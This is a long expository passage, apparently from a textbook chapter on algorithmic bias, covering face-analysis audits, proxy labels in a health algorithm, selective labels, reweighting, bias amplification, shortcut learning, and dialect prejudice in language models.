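Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They built a new test set because existing ones consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in another. The new set used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen because many of their members were women. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

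The new set was not representative of any country's population, which made it a better test. It had about 271 darker-skinned women. A sample of the same size would have had only 56 if their share had been 4.4%, as in one of the older sets. With an error rate near 35%, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points for 271 people and 6 for 56.

The audit measured errors but could not establish their cause because the companies had not published their training data. Outsiders still have this problem. Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, reviewed the documentation of three current systems and found that Amazon and Face++ disclosed too little about their training datasets. Within seven months of the audit, all three audited companies had released new versions with fewer errors and smaller gaps between groups. Amazon's system, which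 the first audit had not covered, still misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women in August 2018.

Face recognition, which judges whether two photographs show the same person, has also become much more accurate, but its error rates still differ between demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of such systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the systems miss true matches at similar rates across groups, but their false match rates differ greatly. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

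These ratios are less certain than they look. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and countries may differ in their cameras and lighting. If one country's visa records more often attach the wrong name to a photograph, its measured false match rate will be too high. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that in practice the gap between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5, though a vendor has an interest in reporting a low figure.

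Some of the gap in face recognition accuracy between racial groups probably comes from training data. Systems developed in Western countries have done better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while systems developed in East Asia have shown the reverse. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, or their photographs were worse, both kinds of system should have done worse on them.

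But a dataset with the same number of images from each group can still be unbalanced. BUPT-Balancedface, a training set, contains equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian face images. Later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. The set also treats "Asian" as a single category. The Federation doubts that anyone could define a completely unbiased dataset, because racial categories are social conventions.

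Face searches by British police show how much these gaps depend on a system's settings and version. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against 19 million custody photographs. According to an official *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, but in limited circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a less strict setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

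The police were using an old version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that, in NIST's tests, the false match rate for the worst-served group fell from 1.9% in the vendor's 2018 version to 0.5% in its 2024 version. By December 2025 the government had bought a replacement that showed no significant differences between groups at suitable settings.

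### Measurement and label bias

Measurement bias can arise when developers record something easy to measure instead of what they want to know. Suresh and Guttag distinguish three problems with such proxies. A proxy may be too simple, as when a university reduces student success to an average grade. The method of measurement may differ between groups. Or the method may be the same but less accurate for some people, as when doctors miss a condition more often in one group, so diagnosis records understate how many people in that group have it.

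Suresh and Guttag use factory inspections to show how measuring groups differently can bias training data. If workers at two sites each make ten mistakes a month, but inspectors catch 80% at one site and 40% at the other, the records will show eight mistakes per worker at the first site and four at the second. A model trained on these records will rate workers at the first site as twice as careless. Checking its predictions against further records collected the same way will seem to confirm this.

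Arrest records are a flawed measure of crime in the same way. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, relies on them. Because police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, the same conduct is more likely to lead to an arrest there. Suresh and Guttag link this unequal measurement to the tool's higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants, though other factors can also produce such a difference. A system's own decisions can also shape the records its next version learns from, a problem covered in a later section.

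Random label errors do less damage than errors that fall mainly on one group. If assessors misread one form in twenty at random, the mistakes weaken the patterns in the data, but a larger sample can compensate. Mistakes concentrated in one group create another pattern, which the model also learns.

The categories used to label data can introduce bias. In a Spanish study of hearing loss, researchers classified participants by occupation because some jobs are noisy. The standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. When the researchers added one, it included 35% of the women and none of the men. Arias-Duart and colleagues count this as labelling bias. Recruiting more women without adding the category would only have misclassified more of them. Systems that classify gender from photographs have a similar problem because they choose between two labels based on appearance. Google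 has removed gender labels from its image analysis service, and Ferreira and Valença consider this better than making the labels more accurate.

### Health costs as a proxy for health

A famous case of label bias is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can usually see only what such a system produces, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, also had the algorithm's inputs, the target it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health records.

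The study covered insured patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to calculate a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

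Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, this requires

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

where R is the score, Y is an outcome in the following year and E is the average. The result depended on the choice of Y. When Y was medical cost, the algorithm nearly passed. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. When Y was the number of active chronic illnesses, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 such illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are important because a count of illnesses depends on doctors having diagnosed them.

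The algorithm's label was total medical cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

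To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping the white patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the 46.5% figure shows the size of the disparity rather than what a better label would achieve.

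Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of these patients who were Black | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
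|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a buyer who judged these models by how well they predicted cost would have picked the one with the fewest Black patients. The Society of Actuaries had also used that measure to compare ten leading tools.

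Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable thing to predict, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The original algorithm had little bias as a predictor of cost, but its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard it was badly biased.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the racial bias in them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

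After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the sample, features or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

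This repair was possible because the manufacturer's data already covered both patients' illnesses and their costs. The new label is still a proxy for patients' needs. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, a count of diagnoses will understate those patients' needs, and the remaining bias will be larger than it appears from the count. The co-worker with the hiring model may be unable to make a similar repair, because his company may have only the assessors' ratings.

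### Outcomes known only for accepted people

Even accurate labels can mislead if they exist only for people who were accepted, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 800 with a regular income and 200 without. It lends to everyone with a regular income. Its loan officers ask the others about their savings, lend only to those who have some, and do not record the answers.

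| Applicants | Number | Loans | Repaid | Would repay if they got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 800 | 800 | 680 (85%) | 680 (85%) |
| Irregular income, with savings | 50 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Irregular income, no savings | 150 | 0 | unknown | 90 (60%) |

In the bank's records, 90% of people with irregular incomes repay, compared with 85% of others, so a model trained on those records will prefer applicants with irregular incomes. But if the model replaces the loan officers and accepts all 200 of these applicants, only 135 (67.5%) will repay. The developers will not discover this by testing on held-back records or by collecting ten more years of the same records, because both cover only people who received loans.

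Without further assumptions, the bank knows only that between 45 and 195 of the 200 would repay, or 22.5% to 97.5%. It could narrow this range by lending to 30 of the rejected applicants at random. If 18 repaid, it would estimate that 60% of the rejected group would repay, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The bank would lose money on the other 12 loans. A company could likewise interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its tool had ranked low, but few hospitals could withhold treatment at random to improve their data.

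Selective labels can also preserve old exclusions. If the bank had never lent to anyone with an irregular income, it would have no labels for such applicants. The model would still score them, but those scores would come entirely from its inductive bias.

### What resampling and reweighting can repair

Developers who cannot collect new data often change how much the existing records count. Suppose a health study has 900 urban and 100 rural participants, but the hospital will use the model on a population that is 60% urban and 40% rural. The usual weight for each person is

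weight = group's share of the intended population / group's share of the data

which gives 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for urban participants and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for rural ones. Resampling has a similar effect. The developers could copy each rural record until it appears six times, giving 900 urban and 600 rural records. Or they could keep all 100 rural records and only 150 urban ones.

Each method corrects the proportions but adds no information about rural patients. Copying a rural patient's record six times does not show how other rural patients differ, and discarding 750 urban records wastes data. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. A standard measure of this is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,000²/2,000 = 500. For estimating an average, the weighted sample is only about as informative as 500 people drawn from the right population. If the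 study had included no rural patients, weighting could not have corrected for their absence.

New participants add information if the developers recruit the right people and measure them properly. Recruiting another 1,000 participants from the same city hospitals would add only about 100 people from rural areas.

Developers can also make data unrepresentative on purpose, to serve a moral standard. Suresh and Guttag suggest that over- or under-sampling may counter historical bias, because the model then learns from a distribution without the undesirable pattern. One method gives each combination of group g and label y the weight

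weight(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where P is a share of the records. Suppose a company's records cover 800 men, of whom 400 have a good rating, and 200 women, of whom 50 do. Overall, 45% have a good rating. Women with a good rating then get a weight of (0.2 × 0.45)/0.05 = 1.8, and men with a good rating get 0.9. Women without one get 0.73, and men without one get 1.1. In the weighted data, 45% of each sex have a good rating.

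The developers deliberately weight the data so that they no longer match the company's past. If women got lower ratings because the company gave them worse assignments, and it now assigns work fairly, the weighted data may match its future ratings better than the original records do. If the company has not changed, the model will overestimate women's ratings. The developers may still prefer it because they think the company's unfairness should not count against applicants.

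Weighting works less well when the labels are wrong. Suppose 90 of the 200 women deserved a good rating, but supervisors gave a bad rating to every woman who had taken a career break, including 40 of those 90. The weights raise the overall share of good ratings among women to 45%, the correct figure, by counting each of the 50 women with good ratings 1.8 times. The share among women with career breaks is still zero, because weighting doesn't change anyone's rating. A model trained on the weighted data can look fair to women on average and still reject every woman who has taken a career break. To help those women, somebody would have to reassess their work.

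Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali argue in *ECHO* that resampling and reweighting cannot guarantee a harmless outcome, because harm also depends on who uses a system and where. Arias-Duart and colleagues mostly give advice on decisions that researchers make before they have any data. They recommend agreeing on who is eligible, checking that the categories fit everyone, and making sure that enough people can complete the study. In the Spanish project, the researchers had to shorten some test protocols because they were too long for participants.

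## How a trained model can exaggerate the bias in its data

If a model only copied the patterns in its data, fixing the data would be enough to remove the bias. In June 2020, someone gave a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns very coarse pictures of faces into sharp ones, and it produced a picture of a white man. The result led to a public argument about whether models only copy the patterns in their data.

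### The dispute over PULSE

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He said the program made everyone look white because its developers had used a network pretrained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that the harms can't be attributed to dataset bias alone.

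The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and he listed features, architecture, objective and deployment as others. But he still thought data was the main cause in modern systems. Engineers used to design features by hand, which let in their own biases, whereas deep networks learn features from raw pixels. He argued that choosing one type of network over another does not favour certain types of people.

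PULSE searches the faces that a pretrained generator, StyleGAN, can produce until it finds one that matches the coarse picture when shrunk, so it doesn't recover the lost detail. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, checked whether their search caused the bias. Neither searching a different region nor restarting from many random points made an apparent difference. The search found a match for 79% of Black people's pictures and 83% of white people's, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. That left the generator as the likely main cause. In another team's analysis, 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces looked white and 10.1% looked Black.

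LeCun was probably right that the bias came from the pretrained network. But these tests do not show how much of it came from the training photographs and how much from the way the generator learned from them. Generators of this type can suffer from mode collapse, producing a narrower range of images than their training set contains. Menon and colleagues accept that mode collapse may have made the bias in the photographs worse.

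The computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected that the result also depends on how developers measure error. Even with data on all Americans, he wrote, minimising squared error would make almost everyone look white, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black. Suppose a low-resolution picture could match ten faces, seven with a skin tone of 0.8 (light) and three with 0.2 (dark). The best single answer is the mean, 0.62, under squared error and the median, 0.8, under absolute error. In this case absolute error gives the majority's skin tone and ignores the minority's, so El Mhamdi had the direction wrong, but he was right that the same data can give different answers under different error measures.

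Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, gave a practical reason to look beyond the data. Resampling and reweighting take a lot of work, and they require developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and to have labels for protected attributes and all their proxies. Hooker thinks that changing the model's design, such as how long it trains, may be less work. Stinson thinks that people in this debate confuse where a bias is located with who is to blame for it. Locating a bias in the data doesn't settle whether the people who collected them were careless. Sometimes nobody can repair the data, as with the Toronto pupils who started school late because of their place in the alphabet, since a repair would have required changing their surnames.

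### Why the most accurate guess overshoots

Suppose women make up 66% of the people in a collection of kitchen photographs, and a model has to label each person as a woman or a man. Some pictures are too dark to tell, so the model can only use the 66% figure for those. If it guesses "woman" every time, it is wrong in 34% of cases. If it guesses "woman" at random 66% of the time, it is wrong in 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 45% of cases. A learner that minimises errors will therefore label the person in every dark picture as a woman, even though only 66% of them are.

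If half of the pictures are dark and the model labels the rest correctly, 83% of all its labels will be "woman". Weak evidence does not help much either. Without the picture, the odds of a woman are about 1.9 to 1, so a picture that favours "man" by 1.5 to 1 still leaves a 56% chance of a woman.

The exaggeration comes from turning a probability into a label. A model that gave each dark picture a 66% probability of showing a woman would match the data on average, but one that chose the more likely label would label every dark picture as a woman. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women at a company got good ratings, and nothing else in the records helps to predict the ratings. A hiring tool that accepts every applicant with a better than even chance of a good rating would then accept all the men and none of the women.

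### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. They used about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the model's labels for new photographs. For each activity, the researchers measured amplification as the increase, from the training data to the model's labels, in the share of people who belonged to the majority sex. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points over all activities and 7.2 points for those where one sex made up at least 70% of the people in the training data, but it occurred in fewer than half of the activities.

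The arithmetic in the kitchen example would produce the jump for cooking if about half of the photographs were undecidable. But it can't fully explain the jump, because this model predicted activity and sex together, so a guess about one could influence the other.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found two serious faults in the measure. One is that it treats half as the neutral share, even when one sex is far more common in the data. In a second collection that Zhao and colleagues used, which shows everyday objects, 71% of the people were men. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, which is below their overall share, but the measure linked ovens with men because 56% is more than half. The model then lowered men's share by another 10 points. This exaggerated the link between women and ovens, but the measure counted it as a reduction in bias.

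The measure also mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. A model could produce this by seeing keyboards wherever there are men, or by seeing men wherever there are keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measure the two separately:

group to outcome: P(T̂ = 1 | A = 1) − P(T = 1 | A = 1)

outcome to group: P(Â = 1 | T = 1) − P(A = 1 | T = 1)

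Here A = 1 means the person belongs to the group, T = 1 means the outcome is true, and a hat marks a prediction. If 75% of the women in a dataset are painting and the model predicts that 90% are, the first measure is 0.15. The full version reverses the sign for pairs of group and outcome that are negatively correlated in the data, then averages over all pairs. For keyboards, the model exaggerated the bias in the second direction. It labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, although it found keyboards in too few pictures of men.

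Wang and Russakovsky then hid the people in the pictures and trained models to predict both the objects and the person's sex.

| Image | Older measure | Group to outcome | Outcome to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Person partly obscured | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Person fully masked | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

Hiding people's sex made the bias worse by the older measure. The newer measure shows that this happened because the models could no longer use a person's sex to guess the objects and instead used the objects to guess the sex, as in the dark kitchen example. However, the difference between partial and full masking is within the random variation between training runs.

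Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues had measured in the second collection by changing the model's cut-off. The model had labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the predicted totals matched the actual ones, the older measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which constrained the sex ratio for each object across the whole test set, had reduced it only to 0.021.

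A measurement of bias amplification from a single training run can be unreliable. When Wang and Russakovsky retrained the same networks from different random starting points, accuracy hardly changed, but amplification varied so much that they could not use it to rank three network designs. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

Amplification can also be expressed entirely in terms of errors, as *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) does for software that grades the work of students who are still learning English. The share of students who get a high score from a model equals the share who deserve one, plus the share who get one they don't deserve, minus the share who deserve one but don't get it. Suppose 60% of fluent students and 40% of learners deserve high scores. If the model gives undeserved high scores to 8% of all fluent students and fails to give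 deserved ones to 4%, then 64% of fluent students get high scores. If those error rates are 3% and 9% for learners, then 34% of learners get high scores. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 30.

A model without errors cannot amplify the bias in its data, so amplification is a poor test of fairness when the labels themselves are slanted. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that any model trained to predict a biased outcome, such as rearrest, will treat traits that correlate with being Black as signs of risk and end up more biased than its data. But Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at nearly every cut-off they tried, so the claim is too general, at least by their measure. Matching the arrest records still did not make COMPAS fair, because it had a large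 racial gap in false positives.

The measured amplification also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Amplification was 0.137 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", and 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, part of the model's training text. Relative to US employment figures it was −0.125, so by that standard the model understated the differences between men and women.

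### What makes it stronger or weaker

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built datasets whose bias they controlled. They took standard collections of small images and randomly labelled half of the classes "positive" and half "negative". Then they inverted some of the images, so that inverted and normal images formed two groups. In one setting they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A network could then do fairly well by checking only whether an image was inverted.

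The networks consistently exaggerated the link between inversion and the label, except when there was no link to amplify or when inversion determined the label completely, which left no room for amplification. This partly supports LeCun, because these networks needed a biased dataset. But for a given dataset, the amount of exaggeration depended on choices unrelated to the data.

One such choice was the network's capacity. Very small and very large networks amplified the bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, here inversion, while a large one can detect both inversion and content and uses inversion to become more confident. Amplification also depended on the penalty on large weights, and was lowest when that penalty was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy. Beyond a certain point, adding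 training images reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks learned accidents of the sample and missed the real pattern.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks were accurate mostly on images that fitted the pattern. Hall and colleagues suspected that this was because inversion is easier to recognise than content, so they swapped the tasks. The networks now had to predict inversion, and content became the group. This time they understated the link early in training. In a further experiment, the researchers blended a photograph showing the class with one showing the group and varied how visible each was. The networks understated the link when the group was hard to see, and amplification grew steadily once the group photograph was more visible than the class photograph.

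This would be worrying if it carried over to hiring, because a CV can reveal someone's sex through a first name or a club but gives only faint signs of future performance. However, Hall and colleagues tested only image tasks with two classes and two artificial groups, and they say other settings need further work. They recommend that developers tune their models to reduce amplification, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group. Hooker's hope that design changes will be less demanding than data repairs is therefore only partly justified.

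Later theory suggests that a gap between groups can grow even without a biased link in the data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias amplification" differently, to compare the gap in error rates when one model is trained on both groups with the gap when each group has its own model. If the separate models have errors of 4 and 6, and the joint model has errors of 3 and 8, the gap grows from 2 to 5, an amplification of 5/2, or 2.5. Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for linear models with a penalty on squared weights, including a simplified stand-in for neural networks. They found that the gap could grow even when the groups were the same size and the data had no misleading feature. In some cases, a suitable penalty or stopping training early prevented this. They acknowledge that some mechanisms may differ in real networks,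 which are not linear.

Developers can change the bias of an image generator without retraining it. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The user chooses how many steps to take, how closely to follow the prompt and how much fresh noise to add during the process. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that such settings could raise or lower the share of stereotyped images that the same trained model produced. They had expected close adherence to the prompt to increase bias, because it pushes pictures towards the typical member of a class.

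Some apparent amplification in image generators comes from a faulty comparison. Roos and colleagues cite work by Seshadri and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes. Much of the excess disappeared once Seshadri and colleagues accounted for the difference between the detailed captions in the training data and the short, neutral prompts in the test. Suppose a dataset has 80 pictures of female nurses and 20 of male nurses, and 10 of the men are captioned "male nurse". Women make up 80 of the 90 pictures captioned simply "nurse", or 89%. A generator that produces 89% women for the prompt "nurse" matches those pictures exactly, but it seems to amplify bias when compared with the 80% in the whole dataset.

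All this makes it hard to get a chosen result by adjusting the data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) considers a developer who wants women to appear in a model's output at the rate in official employment statistics. Setting women's share of the training data to that rate is not enough, and no existing training method reliably produces that rate in the output.

### Shortcut learning

Hall and colleagues' networks relied on inversion because it was the easier of two clues. Shortcut learning occurs when a learner adopts an easy rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. When two rules fit the training data equally well, a network tends to learn the easier one, a tendency called simplicity bias.

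Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, so it had learned to play well but with the wrong goal.

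More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the two rules would have kept earning the same reward. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when more data does help. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels, whose length is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. The learner switches from the shortcut to the right rule when N exceeds

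(L of right rule − L of shortcut) / (D of shortcut − D of right rule)

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the right rule takes 1,100. If the shortcut needs 0.5 extra bits per example and the right rule needs none, the model switches to the right rule at 2,000 examples. If the shortcut is more reliable and needs only 0.05 extra bits, the model switches at 20,000. In the coin example, the shortcut needs no extra bits, so the model never switches. To change that, the developers would have to put the coin somewhere else in some of the levels.

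Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a shortcut that gave the right answer only part of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. When colour was less reliable, they switched after fewer examples.

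In a second version, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did but took many examples to learn. More data did harm here, because the networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples but switched to the watermarks when they had more. A medical model might do something similar if it learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of disease. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only on a task designed to make the clues easy to separate.

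So more data removes a shortcut only if the shortcut does worse than the right rule on the training data. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data can also help, because a network that already recognises shapes needs fewer new bits to use them. Using a larger network is less reliable. Subramonian and colleagues cite work by Sagawa and colleagues in which adding weights reduced overall error but could lower accuracy for minority groups because of misleading features.

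### Compression and private training

Developers often shrink a trained network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes some of the weights, and quantization stores weights with fewer digits. Either can reduce accuracy for small groups while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged, which makes the loss easy to miss.

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most were also harder for people to classify. Pruning reduced accuracy mainly on rare kinds of image, and pruned networks performed worse on corrupted images. Heavy pruning had a much more uneven effect than the forms of quantization the researchers tried, which gives developers who can choose between the two a reason to prefer quantization. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends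 giving some groups' errors more weight in training, or minimising the error of the worst-off group.

Differential privacy, the technique that protects individual records, reduces accuracy for rare groups because the usual method caps each record's influence on every training step and then adds random noise. Suppose 990 ordinary records each push a weight up with a strength of 1, while 10 unusual records, which the model still gets wrong, each push it down with a strength of 10. A cap of 1 leaves the ordinary records' total push at 990 but cuts the unusual records' total from 100 to 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 would then obscure that remaining push of 10.

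Stinson gives the example of people with disabilities, whose records are often outliers. Either these people are easy to identify in the data, or the method blurs their records so much that the data no longer represent them.

Giving their errors extra weight cannot fully solve this, because the limit is part of the privacy guarantee. In the strictest version, adding or removing one person may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developers choose. For a group of k people, the factor is at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, five people can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65, however the developers train the model. For 500 people, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. To learn much about the group of five, the developers would have to find more people like them or weaken the guarantee.

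## Bias in language models from pretraining to prompting

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An employer can screen applicants with a language model, without training a model of its own, by giving it a CV and asking whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

Developers make such a model in stages. They collect text, mostly from the web, and filter it. They train a network to predict this text, then fine-tune the resulting base model on people's ratings of its answers. The employer then adds standing instructions and a prompt for each CV. Bias can enter at any of these stages, and a later stage can hide an earlier bias without removing it.

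### Choosing and filtering the text

Web text includes spam, pornography and abuse, so developers try to remove the worst of it. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which discards every page that contains a listed word. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the blocklist used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including language that LGBTQ+ communities use to discuss sexual health. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that it also disproportionately removed African American English.

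Suppose 1% of pages are about gay men's health, and a listed word appears on 40% of them but on only 2% of other pages. Removing every page that contains a listed word reduces the share of pages about gay men's health from 1% to about 0.6%. The pages that remain on the subject are also unrepresentative, because none of them contain the listed words.

Newer filters use classifiers that score a page for toxicity or quality. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also left groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented.

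*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters may do more damage than toxicity filters. It compared the filters' scores for slang terms with how well a small model trained on filtered data predicted text containing those terms. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and the rarity of some terms might explain both their low quality scores and the model's poor predictions. Training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data would be a better test.

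### Learning to predict the next word

During pretraining, the network's weights change so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the training text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times as often as "he" in that text, the best prediction makes "she" nine times as likely as "he". A base model therefore learns the associations in its text, whether or not they are true of the world.

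Comparing base models with fine-tuned ones helps to show which biases come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the fine-tuned models did. The base models had not been tuned on ratings, so their bias must have come from pretraining. The difference suggests that fine-tuning can reduce this bias but does not always do so.

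### Fine-tuning on human ratings

In a common method of fine-tuning, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

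This procedure can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly absolute one in the model. Suppose raters choose an answer in standard English over the same answer in dialect 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of standard English increase by a factor of about 58, so a model that had used both equally often would use dialect in fewer than 2% of its answers. If β is 1, it would use dialect in 40% of them, as often as the raters chose it.

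*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and were on average 4% less accurate on them. The raters may have disliked the dialect, or the models may have been trained on too little of it, since it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. To separate these explanations, developers would have to keep the same pretrained model and change only the raters.

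### Dialect prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning can make a prejudice harder to see without removing it. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English or standard American English and measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives describing the writer. The models associated the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, such as "dirty" and "lazy".

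When the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, the same models were comparatively positive about them. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither training with human feedback nor increasing model size removed the prejudice against the dialect.

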